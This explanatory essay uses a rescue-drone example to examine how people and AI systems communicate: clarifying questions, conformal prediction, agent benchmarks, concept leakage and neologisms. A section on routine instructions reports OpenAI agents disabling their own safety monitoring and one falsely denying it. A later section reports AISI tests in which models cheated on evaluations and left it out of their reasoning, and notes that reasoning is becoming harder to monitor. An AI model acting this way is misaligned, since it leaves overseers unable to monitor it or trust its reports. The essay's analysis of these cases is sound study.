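EASA distinguishes two ways a listener can get a spoken message wrong. In a misunderstanding, the listener fails to recover the whole literal meaning. In a misinterpretation, the listener recovers the literal meaning but fills in what the speaker left unsaid in a way the speaker didn't intend. For example, a drone's software misunderstands an order if static reduces it to "search the … bank", and misinterprets it if it receives "search the bank" in full but picks the wrong side of the river. A literal read-back can reveal the missing word, but not that the software has picked the wrong bank.

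Six objectives in Issue 02, HF-10 to HF-15, apply to systems that use natural speech.

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Example with the rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| HF-10 | Process the user's requests, responses and reactions, and acknowledge what they intend | It answers "Searching the outer bank" |
| HF-11 | Notify users that they may have misunderstood | It reports 15% battery, she replies "fifty, good", and it repeats the figure |
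| HF-12 | Recognise from users' words or actions that they may have misinterpreted something | It reports "returning", and she sends someone to the wrong landing site |
| HF-13 | Resolve a confirmed misunderstanding or misinterpretation | It names the landing site and marks it on her map |
| HF-14 | Avoid interfering with the user's other conversations and work | It waits until she has finished talking to the boat crew |
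| HF-15 | Inform users of its capabilities and limits | It tells her that it cannot detect people under water |

To meet HF-12, a system can look for signs of trouble, such as several similar requests in a short time or a correction soon after an action. For HF-13, EASA suggests repeating the message with emphasis on the part that went wrong, asking a question, adding context or the reason for the message, or switching to a visual or tactile signal. An explanation can therefore help with repair even when the original message didn't need one. HF-14 allows an urgent message to interrupt a less important conversation.

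HF-11 and HF-12 concern the user's mistakes, and the machine's mistakes get less attention. The guidance on HF-10 asks for an interface that lets users easily detect wrong interpretations, and a user who keeps repeating an order may be a sign of one. But no objective requires the machine to ask about an ambiguous order before it acts. The guidance tells the machine to extract the user's intention and then act on it. It lists clarifying questions only as a way to resolve a problem that someone has already noticed, and by then a drone near a power line may have hit it.

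### The rule for asking

A machine should ask when the chance of misreading an order, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of the question:

p × L > c.

Here p is the chance of a misreading, L is the loss it would cause, and c covers the supervisor's time and any harm from the delay.

Suppose a drone is following a drifting canoe when the supervisor sends "HOLD". As before, the software assigns a probability of 0.9 to "hover" and 0.1 to "keep heading". If the drone hovers when she meant it to keep its heading, it will lose sight of the canoe, which counts as a loss of 100. Asking a question counts as a loss of 2. The expected loss from hovering without asking is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the drone should ask. With these values, even a 3% chance of a misreading would justify a question.

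Over empty water, an unwanted hover might mean a loss of only 5. The expected loss is then 0.5, so the drone should hover without asking and let her correct it if necessary. The drone may therefore need to ask about an ambiguous word in one place but not about the same word in another.

The drone also needs a holding action, something to do while it waits. It would lose the canoe if it hovered, so it should keep following until she answers. If no holding action is safe, waiting may do more harm than a wrong guess.

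The rule assumes that asking resolves the ambiguity and that the estimated probability of a misreading is accurate. If overconfident software estimated that probability at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would calculate an expected loss of 1 and not ask.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed KnowNo, a way to deal with a model's inaccurate confidence. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold based on how confident the model was in the right answer in past cases.

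The robot's language model first writes four possible next steps for an instruction, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. In advance, the researchers collect a set of scenarios, typically 400, and label the correct option in each. The score for a scenario is

κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct option),

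so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.

The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The threshold q is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the N scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, that is the 341st score. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts. If more than one remains, it shows them to a person and asks.

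The method works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the correct option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly inaccurate, although the robot asks more questions with a worse model.

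Suppose the order is "HOLD" and q is 0.93. The drone keeps every reading with a confidence of at least 0.07. Both "hover" (0.9) and "keep heading" (0.1) qualify, so it asks for clarification. If q were 0.85, the cut-off would be 0.15 and the drone would hover without asking.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. A kitchen robot with a target of 85% chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked in 67% of trials, while a simpler method had to ask in 81% to do as well. The robot completed the task in only 76% of trials because it sometimes made mistakes in seeing or gripping objects, and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan.

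The guarantee holds on average over scenarios like those in the calibration set. A drone calibrated on summer searches has no such guarantee in a winter flood. The method also counts all errors equally, while the rule for asking gives more weight to more serious ones. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave is worse than fetching the wrong drink, but both count as one failure. A designer could partly fix this by calibrating dangerous orders separately and choosing a lower error rate for them.

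### When language-model agents ask

Newer agents can converse fluently, but in tests from 2026 they were poor at deciding when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and put three to five obstacles in each. Some removed necessary information, and others made a request ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions that addressed one of the obstacles. The results for database tasks were:

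| Model | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Obstacles resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The best model solved only about one in ten programming tasks when it had to ask clarifying questions. The success rate was low partly because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to pass. But the GPT models also usually made an assumption and carried on instead of asking, and about two thirds of Gemini's questions on the database tasks were irrelevant.

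Many ambiguities only become visible once the work is under way, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of obstacles it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, the order "Search the island" becomes ambiguous only when the drone arrives and finds that the flood has divided the island in two.

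A question can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at fixed points during the work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding within three attempts. Agents that learned it 10% of the way through had a 78% chance, nearly as good as having it from the start. At 30% of the way through, the chance was 50%, and at 70% the information no longer helped.

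Information about which data to use stayed valuable for longer, but agents that received it 90% of the way through a task did worse than agents that never received it (25% against 33%). In a set of programming tasks, however, rules and limits still helped when supplied that late.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with an upper bound. If C is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information, a question can be worth at most 1 − C times its original value, because the agent cannot undo what it has done. In the "HOLD" example, a question worth 10 at first would be worth at most 2 when C reaches 0.8, which only equals what is lost by asking.

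They also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is far too late for a question about the goal.

Some agents start carrying out an order before checking that they can complete it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one. They cancelled the flight, then found that no suitable seat was available and told the user. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should act in one but refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13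 models scored below 50%.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but greater skill may not be enough, because Liu and colleagues found that knowing when not to act was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Just telling a model to ask also works poorly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

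Training seems more promising. Li and colleagues reward a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking questions whose answers make the correct result more likely. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained for a similar purpose, asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly in 84% of all cases whether it needed to ask. It was still wrong about one time in six, and the score doesn't distinguish trivial mistakes from dangerous ones.

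### Routine instructions taken as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had earlier been told not to send messages, and it applied that instruction to automatic security alerts as well. Another removed a monitor so that a program would match an existing one, then told the user that it had not removed it.

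The first instruction was ambiguous because "messages" can include alerts. But almost nobody who tells an agent not to send messages during a search wants it to silence a security system. Under the rule for asking, even a small doubt should have led the agent to ask, since a question would have taken someone a few seconds and switching off an alarm could do great harm.

OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed them not to. It suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish a task, but said that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* adds that the company was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

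If the agents honestly misread the scope of their instructions, better wording and more questions should help. But if they were looking for an excuse, they could find one in almost any instruction, and they would have no reason to ask a question that might bring a refusal. The false denial also means that a supervisor can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

A firm rule would cover both possibilities better than case-by-case judgement. The rule could be that an agent never takes an instruction as permission to weaken monitoring unless the instruction explicitly names the monitor. Software outside the agent's control would have to enforce this rule. Reuters reports that OpenAI was making it harder for its models to disable monitoring.

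### Two-way intelligibility

The dialogues so far are mostly about what a person wants, but a person and a machine can also disagree about the facts, such as whether a shape in the water is a jacket. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) offer a protocol for such cases, based on an idea that three of them proposed in 2022. Each side sends a prediction with an explanation, and the protocol tests whether the other side can use it.

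Every message has a tag. "Init" opens a session and "term" ends it. In between, each side compares the other's prediction and explanation with its own and replies with one of four tags. "Ratify" signals agreement, and "revise" means the sender has changed its hypothesis. "Refute" and "reject" both express disagreement.

Six axioms define when an explanation counts as intelligible, three for each direction between person and machine. A machine's explanation is intelligible to a person if the person ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. The same three conditions apply to a person's explanation to a machine. An exchange has one-way intelligibility if an explanation meets a condition in only one direction, and two-way intelligibility if this happens in both.

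A refutation counts as a sign that an explanation was intelligible, because people usually have to grasp a reason before they can dispute it. In one example, a machine classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid, partly because cloudy areas in the lungs were improbable. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation omitted a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The machine was probably wrong, but its explanation was intelligible because it let the radiologist identify the error.

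The rescue drone could use the protocol in a similar way. It opens a session with the prediction "jacket" and the explanation that the shape gives off no heat. The supervisor refutes this, because a wetsuit in cold water can hide a person's warmth. The drone revises its prediction to "possibly a person". She ratifies the revision, and the session ends. Her refutation makes the drone's explanation intelligible to her. Her explanation is intelligible to the drone if the drone now recognises people in wetsuits more reliably. A changed label alone would not be enough, since the drone might change its label after any objection.

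Like other dialogues about explanations, the protocol does not naturally accommodate orders. It also assumes that both sides already agree on when two predictions match and when two explanations agree. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that communication generally becomes complex without this common understanding, and that defining agreement in ordinary language may take extra work.

Ratification is also weak evidence that someone has understood. A supervisor who ratifies everything without reading it would satisfy the axiom every time.

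### Questions that nobody reads

Frequent questions could tire supervisors until they approve everything by reflex. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied clarifying questions in software engineering, found that extra questions can waste users' effort without improving the result, and can fill the agent's working context with irrelevant answers. This is not evidence of careless approval, though wasted effort could plausibly lead to it.

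A robot gains nothing by asking for help if the helper approves its top choice without thinking. In another of the experiments by Ren and colleagues, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. It asked for help in 92% of trials and chose a correct plan in 76%. Without help, when it always took the option it was most confident in, it succeeded in 41%. A tired helper who approved that option every time would bring the robot back to 41%. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it assumes that people answer faithfully.

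The rule for asking can take the problem into account. Let r be the chance that the supervisor reads the question properly and corrects a misreading. The machine should then ask when

p × L × r > c.

For "HOLD", the left side is 10 if she always reads the question, but only 2 if she reads one question in five, which makes asking no better than guessing. Each trivial question takes a few seconds to answer and may also lower r for the questions that follow.

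The objection is therefore a good argument against asking too many questions, but not against asking any. Several of the agents tested in 2026 asked too few. A benchmark that rewarded agents only for resolving obstacles would encourage them to ask about everything, so Trinh and colleagues combine the share of obstacles resolved with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four of five obstacles but asks 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

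A supervisor can easily answer "yes" to "Shall I hover?" without thinking, but has to choose when asked "Hover here, or keep following the canoe?" The second form also protects against mistaking a filler word for approval, as one agent did when it took "continué" as permission to install software.

When an action is easy to reverse, the drone can skip the question and announce how it interpreted the order, for example by saying "Hovering here". The supervisor needs to respond only if the interpretation is wrong. This is much less tiring for her than answering questions, but the drone takes her silence as consent, and she may be silent because she didn't hear. The drone should therefore wait for an answer before doing something it can't undo.

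## Whether human and machine mean the same thing by a word

Read-backs and clarifying questions also consist of words, so they may not reveal that the human and the machine use a word differently. Suppose a supervisor orders a drone to report injured people after a flood. The drone's neural network learned "injured" from photographs in which nearly every injured person was lying down. The drone reads back "Reporting injured people", then reports sleeping campers and flies past a standing man with a broken arm.

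This drone lacks concept alignment, the condition that a machine's internal concept and the human concept of the same name have the same meaning.

### The name transfer game

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but most patients would find it meaningless. A reader can misunderstand even a familiar word if the people who labelled the training data used it differently.

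In their model, a machine and a person observe the same scene. The machine turns an image into internal variables, and the person turns it into named concepts. The person's concepts need not be the causes of what the person sees. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people could describe, but anyone can call it red. They argue that communication is feasible if the names of the person's concepts can be transferred to the machine's variables without a change of meaning.

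They imagine giving the person a set of knobs and a display of the machine's variables. Each knob changes one property of the scene, such as an object's colour. The person turns the colour knob, sees which variable changes, and names that variable "colour".

The game works if the machine's variables are aligned with the person's concepts. For each variable M_j, this means that

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

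where G_π(j) is the one concept that matches the variable, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is the rule that turns the concept into the variable. There are two conditions:

- Only the matching knob moves the variable. If the colour stays the same, changing the shape has no effect on the "colour" variable.
- Turning the knob in one direction always moves the variable in one direction, on average.

Researchers have often linked interpretability to the first condition, which they call disentanglement, but that condition isn't enough. Suppose a drone's "heat" variable rises with temperature up to 20 degrees and then falls. The variable depends only on temperature, but it could give the same reading for cold driftwood and warm skin.

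Some human concepts also affect each other. Heating metal changes its colour, so a change in temperature should change the machine's variables for both temperature and colour. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, and to groups of variables that belong together, such as the coordinates of a position. The person must then be able to follow how the whole group changes. The researchers suggest testing this with users, because it depends on what each person knows and can work out.

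### How an accurate concept can leak

An explanation in terms of concepts could show whether colour or shape mattered, which the heatmap of the red sports car could not. But this works only if the variable called "colour" carries information only about colour. Researchers usually check a learned concept's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with human labels, but this check can miss a serious fault.

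Suppose a drone sorts floating objects by colour. Its network gives each object a "red" score, and the software labels the object red if the score is above 0.5.

| Object | "Red" score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Red buoy (round) | 0.8 | Red |
| Red kayak (long) | 0.9 | Red |
| Blue buoy (round) | 0.1 | Not red |
| Blue kayak (long) | 0.2 | Not red |

All four labels are correct, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. But turning the shape knob changes the "red" score by 0.1, so the score also carries information about shape, which is called concept leakage.

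Now suppose another program receives only this score and has to decide whether the object is a kayak. It can be right every time by answering "kayak" for 0.9 and 0.2, even though colour is unrelated to shape in this set and a score that carried only colour would leave it guessing. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as the difference in average log-likelihood between the best predictor that uses the concept and the best one that doesn't. If the four objects are equally common, guessing scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 and the program scores log₂ 1 = 0. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

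The drone could then report that it stopped over an object "because of its colour", since the "red" score was the only input to that decision. The supervisor would expect the drone to treat red buoys and red kayaks alike. If she thought colour was a poor reason and told the drone to ignore it, the drone would lose its only means of recognising kayaks.

Replacing the score with the yes-or-no label would stop the leak in this example. Some researchers have blamed leakage on the use of continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts, but Marconato and colleagues think the cause is a failure to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. A yes-or-no label can leak too. If the software labels one blue object in ten as red, and all the mislabeled objects are kayaks, its accuracy is still 95%, but the label "red" raises the chance that an object is a kayak from 50% to 55%.

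Leakage also occurred in an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe. A network learned to report the shape and size of white figures on a black background. The training images had complete labels for both concepts, and every figure was in the centre. The test images had figures near the top-right or bottom-left corner. A classifier that received only the shape and size variables could tell the two corners apart better than chance, although neither concept involves position. Position never varied in training, so the network never had to learn to keep it out of those variables.

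They prove that aligned concepts cannot leak in this way. To check for alignment, however, a designer has to change one property at a time, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real river.

### Right answers with the wrong names

A machine can also have clean concepts and the wrong names for them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a machine as interpretable to a user if two routes lead to the same result. One route applies the machine's rule m to an input x and translates the answer into the user's terms. The other translates the input first and then applies the user's own reasoning, h. With τ for the translation, the requirement is

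τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Nobody could check this for every possible image, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues therefore compare the two routes over a small set of concepts, which must retain everything relevant to the decision. They call a translation "sound" if the original word and its translation apply to the same objects.

But a translation can be sound even if the labels are misleading. In their example, a machine with Latin names for its internal concepts classifies digits as even or odd. Given a zero, it switches "unum" on and "nulla" off, and outputs "par", or even. The two routes agree if "unum" translates as "zero" and "nulla" as "one". Since "unum" is Latin for "one", anyone who took the labels at face value would think the digit was a one.

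The same thing could happen in a rescue drone whose training rewards it only for hovering over people and flying past empty jackets.

| In the water | Network A's internal label | Network B's internal label | What both drones do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | "Person" | "Jacket" | Hover |
| An empty jacket | "Jacket" | "Person" | Fly on |

No test of the drones' behaviour could distinguish the networks, but a supervisor who asked network B for a map of all the people would get a map of jackets. As in Lewis's signalling game, the opposite code works just as well for those who share it. The parts of network B that choose the action learned this code during training, but the supervisor never learned it.

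Barbiero and colleagues conclude that designers need more information to choose between such translations. Designers can set the names during training by labelling the concepts as well as the final answers, or they can examine the trained network and correct its labels. If they already knew that the drone's network was either A or B, one photograph of a person would show which. Real networks have many more concepts, some of which may match no human word, so designers need far more examples.

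### Symbols as a common language

People can also choose the shared words first and require the machine to use them. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems should be able to communicate in symbols that people already understand, whether or not the systems use symbols internally. Otherwise people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded movements. Raw data can convey skills that are hard to put into words, but it is a cumbersome way to convey an explicit rule. For a supervisor, telling a drone to avoid power lines is much easier than teaching it to do so by comparing many pairs of recorded flights.

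In their design, the machine makes decisions with its own internal model, and a separate layer translates between that model and human words. People can supply examples that fit each word and examples that don't, and the software trains a classifier to tell them apart. This ties words to things in the world, whereas the ontology for mission orders defines words by their relations to other terms.

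The group's Blackbox project uses such a layer for explanations. When a user asks why the system chose its plan instead of the one they expected, the software samples the opaque internal model and builds a partial model of each action's requirements and cost in the user's words. For example, it might explain that a drone did not descend at the bend because descending requires "clear of power line". The software also estimates how uncertain this explanation is, because the classifiers make mistakes and there may be too few samples.

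Another of the group's systems, EXPAND, lets a person give advice through the layer. The person names the objects that matter in a scene, and object-detection software marks them in the image. The learning system works directly on pixels, so without this software the person would have to mark the regions by hand.

Any such vocabulary is likely to be incomplete. Suppose a supervisor steers a drone in a wide curve around a swan's nest, and the software has words for height and distance from the bank but none for nests. It may conclude that she wants the drone to stay 30 metres from the bank everywhere. Kambhampati and colleagues want systems to recognise that a word is missing and work with the person to add it. They also suggest that a system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has inferred, to avoid false conclusions like this one.

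A symbolic layer may also misdescribe the process underneath. Kambhampati and colleagues present their symbolic models as approximations, and Marconato and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that extracted concepts hold the same information as the machine's internal state. The drone might report that it avoided the bend because of the power line when its internal model had actually reacted to the line's shadow. A supervisor who believed the report would not expect the drone to behave differently on a cloudy day, when the line casts no shadow.

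This objection applies mainly to the reasons a machine gives for its actions. An order to stay above 40 metres has worked if the drone stays above 40 metres, whatever happens inside it. A supervisor can compare a status report with readings from other sensors, and an announced action with what the drone does next. She can check a reported reason only when a situation arises in which it and the true reason would lead to different behaviour. The case for symbolic orders and status reports is therefore stronger than the case for symbolic explanations.

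Some models avoid the problem by deciding from the named concepts, so that the explanation and the decision use the same variables. Leakage can undo this benefit. The drone that sorted floating objects decided from the "red" score alone, but its decision still depended on shape because the score also carried information about shape.

### New words for people and models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that existing words are enough. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has some concepts the other lacks. Even concepts that seem shared would probably differ on close inspection. But people can learn some of the machines' concepts. Other researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

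Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or neologisms, for both kinds of concept. One benefit is that a new word doesn't encourage people to assume a familiar meaning. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of sentences fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would have reminded people that this concept may differ from the human one. Similarly, "injured-M" on the drone's display could have warned the supervisor not to rely on the everyday meaning, though she would not have learned from it what the machine's concept covered.

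One objection is that machines will come to share human concepts as they get larger and better. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically change a model's response, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Another objection is that existing words can describe any concept. They concede this may be possible but think it would be impractical, like describing a house every time instead of using the word "house".

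That is a good argument for concepts that people use constantly. In supervision, though, a relief supervisor may not know the new words, just as they may not know a practised team's private language. This is a reason to prefer the familiar symbols that Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, although they accept that superhuman systems may sometimes have to teach people new concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues first ran small tests on Gemma, an open language model from Google. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the correct number. Using a new word that stood for variety greatly improved that chance. Another new word stood for Gemma's own notion of a good answer. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, which was consistent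 with its often scoring refusals lowest. They would not have learned this about Gemma's standards by using the ordinary word "good".

### What neologism learning achieved

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., October 2025) reported a fuller test on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small version of the model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding. Each training example contained a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", one response with the desired property, and one without it. None of the examples defined the word.

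They then asked Gemma what the word meant, which they call self-verbalization. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed Gemma's replies to twelve such questions into an instruction. The researchers tested this instruction by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They also tested single words that Gemma had offered as synonyms. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each method closed. A score above 100% means Gemma's answers showed the property more strongly than the examples did.

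| Property of the answer | New word | Instruction from Gemma's descriptions | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. Gemma could also often describe the words usefully, which surprised the researchers because it had only seen examples of their use.

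The descriptions are less reliable as a guide for people, because the test measures how they affect the model, not whether a person would understand them. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. An ordinary English word can therefore affect a model in a way its user would not expect.

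The instruction for "wrong" has a related problem. It was to sound enthusiastic and slightly confused, or to reply with a random word or string of characters. It scored 127% because the test measured only how wrong the answers were. A person who read the instruction would expect obvious nonsense, and could be misled if the new word also produced plausible mistakes.

Some of the words also worked in combination. The researchers trained three words together, one each for answers that were short, contained many numbers, or were more probable according to a stronger model. When a request used all three, the new words scored 0.48 out of 1, and worked examples in the prompt scored 0.39. When a request asked only for a short answer, worked examples did better, scoring 0.92 against the new word's 0.74.

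The main attraction for supervision is that the rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word. Designers could therefore add an order without affecting existing ones. A rescue team might teach a model the word "strainer" from examples. Such training may be necessary because unfamiliar words can confuse language models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance.

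So far, the model can read the new words but cannot write them, so it could not use "strainer" in a report. The experiments also covered only properties of text, and nobody had to make a decision based on what a new word meant.

### Written reasoning as a report

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes this as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can monitor the text for signs of bad intent. A supervisor reads the text as a report on what the machine is doing, though the model produces it to work through the task rather than to communicate with her.

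An autonomous system's report can be unclear, incomplete or false, and each fault needs a different remedy. Suppose a language model directs a drone that skips the fourth leg of a search because its battery is low.

| Fault | What the model writes | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | "Leg 4 dealt with", which could mean searched or skipped | Clearer wording, or a question |
| Incomplete | "Battery low, returning after leg 5", with nothing about leg 4 | A separate record of where the drone flew |
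| False | "Leg 4 searched" | The same record, kept where the model cannot change it |

Developers can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less clear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses design changes that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, and suggests that developers might decide against them. Machine-only synonyms could cause a less obvious problem, because a sentence in which the model used "lack" in its own sense while reasoning might look normal and mislead anyone who read it.

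AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening, including visible reasoning. Recent models can solve much harder mathematical problems without writing down any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties weakened faster than they had expected.

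OpenAI researchers found a similar trend in their company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. They attributed it partly to the models' greater ability and partly to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A gap in the written reasoning is therefore not in itself a sign of deception, but it is as ambiguous to the supervisor as the alarm's silence was on the *Royal Majesty*.

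Omissions matter most when a model breaks a rule. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which five leading models each did 475 runs and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Their written reasoning was often incomplete because it did not mention the cheating. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. An answer that denied the cheating would be false, while one that merely left it out would be incomplete. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. In some runs, the model openly considered in its reasoning whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway, so a supervisor who read the reasoning in time could have stepped in.

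Clearer wording cannot recover steps that a model never wrote down. The OpenAI researchers recommend checking actions, results and the network's internal processes as well as the written reasoning. For the search drone, this means taking the list of completed legs from the navigation system instead of the model's text. That list would show that the drone had skipped leg 4, but not what the network had counted as a person on the other legs. The designers would have to test that with labelled images before the mission.
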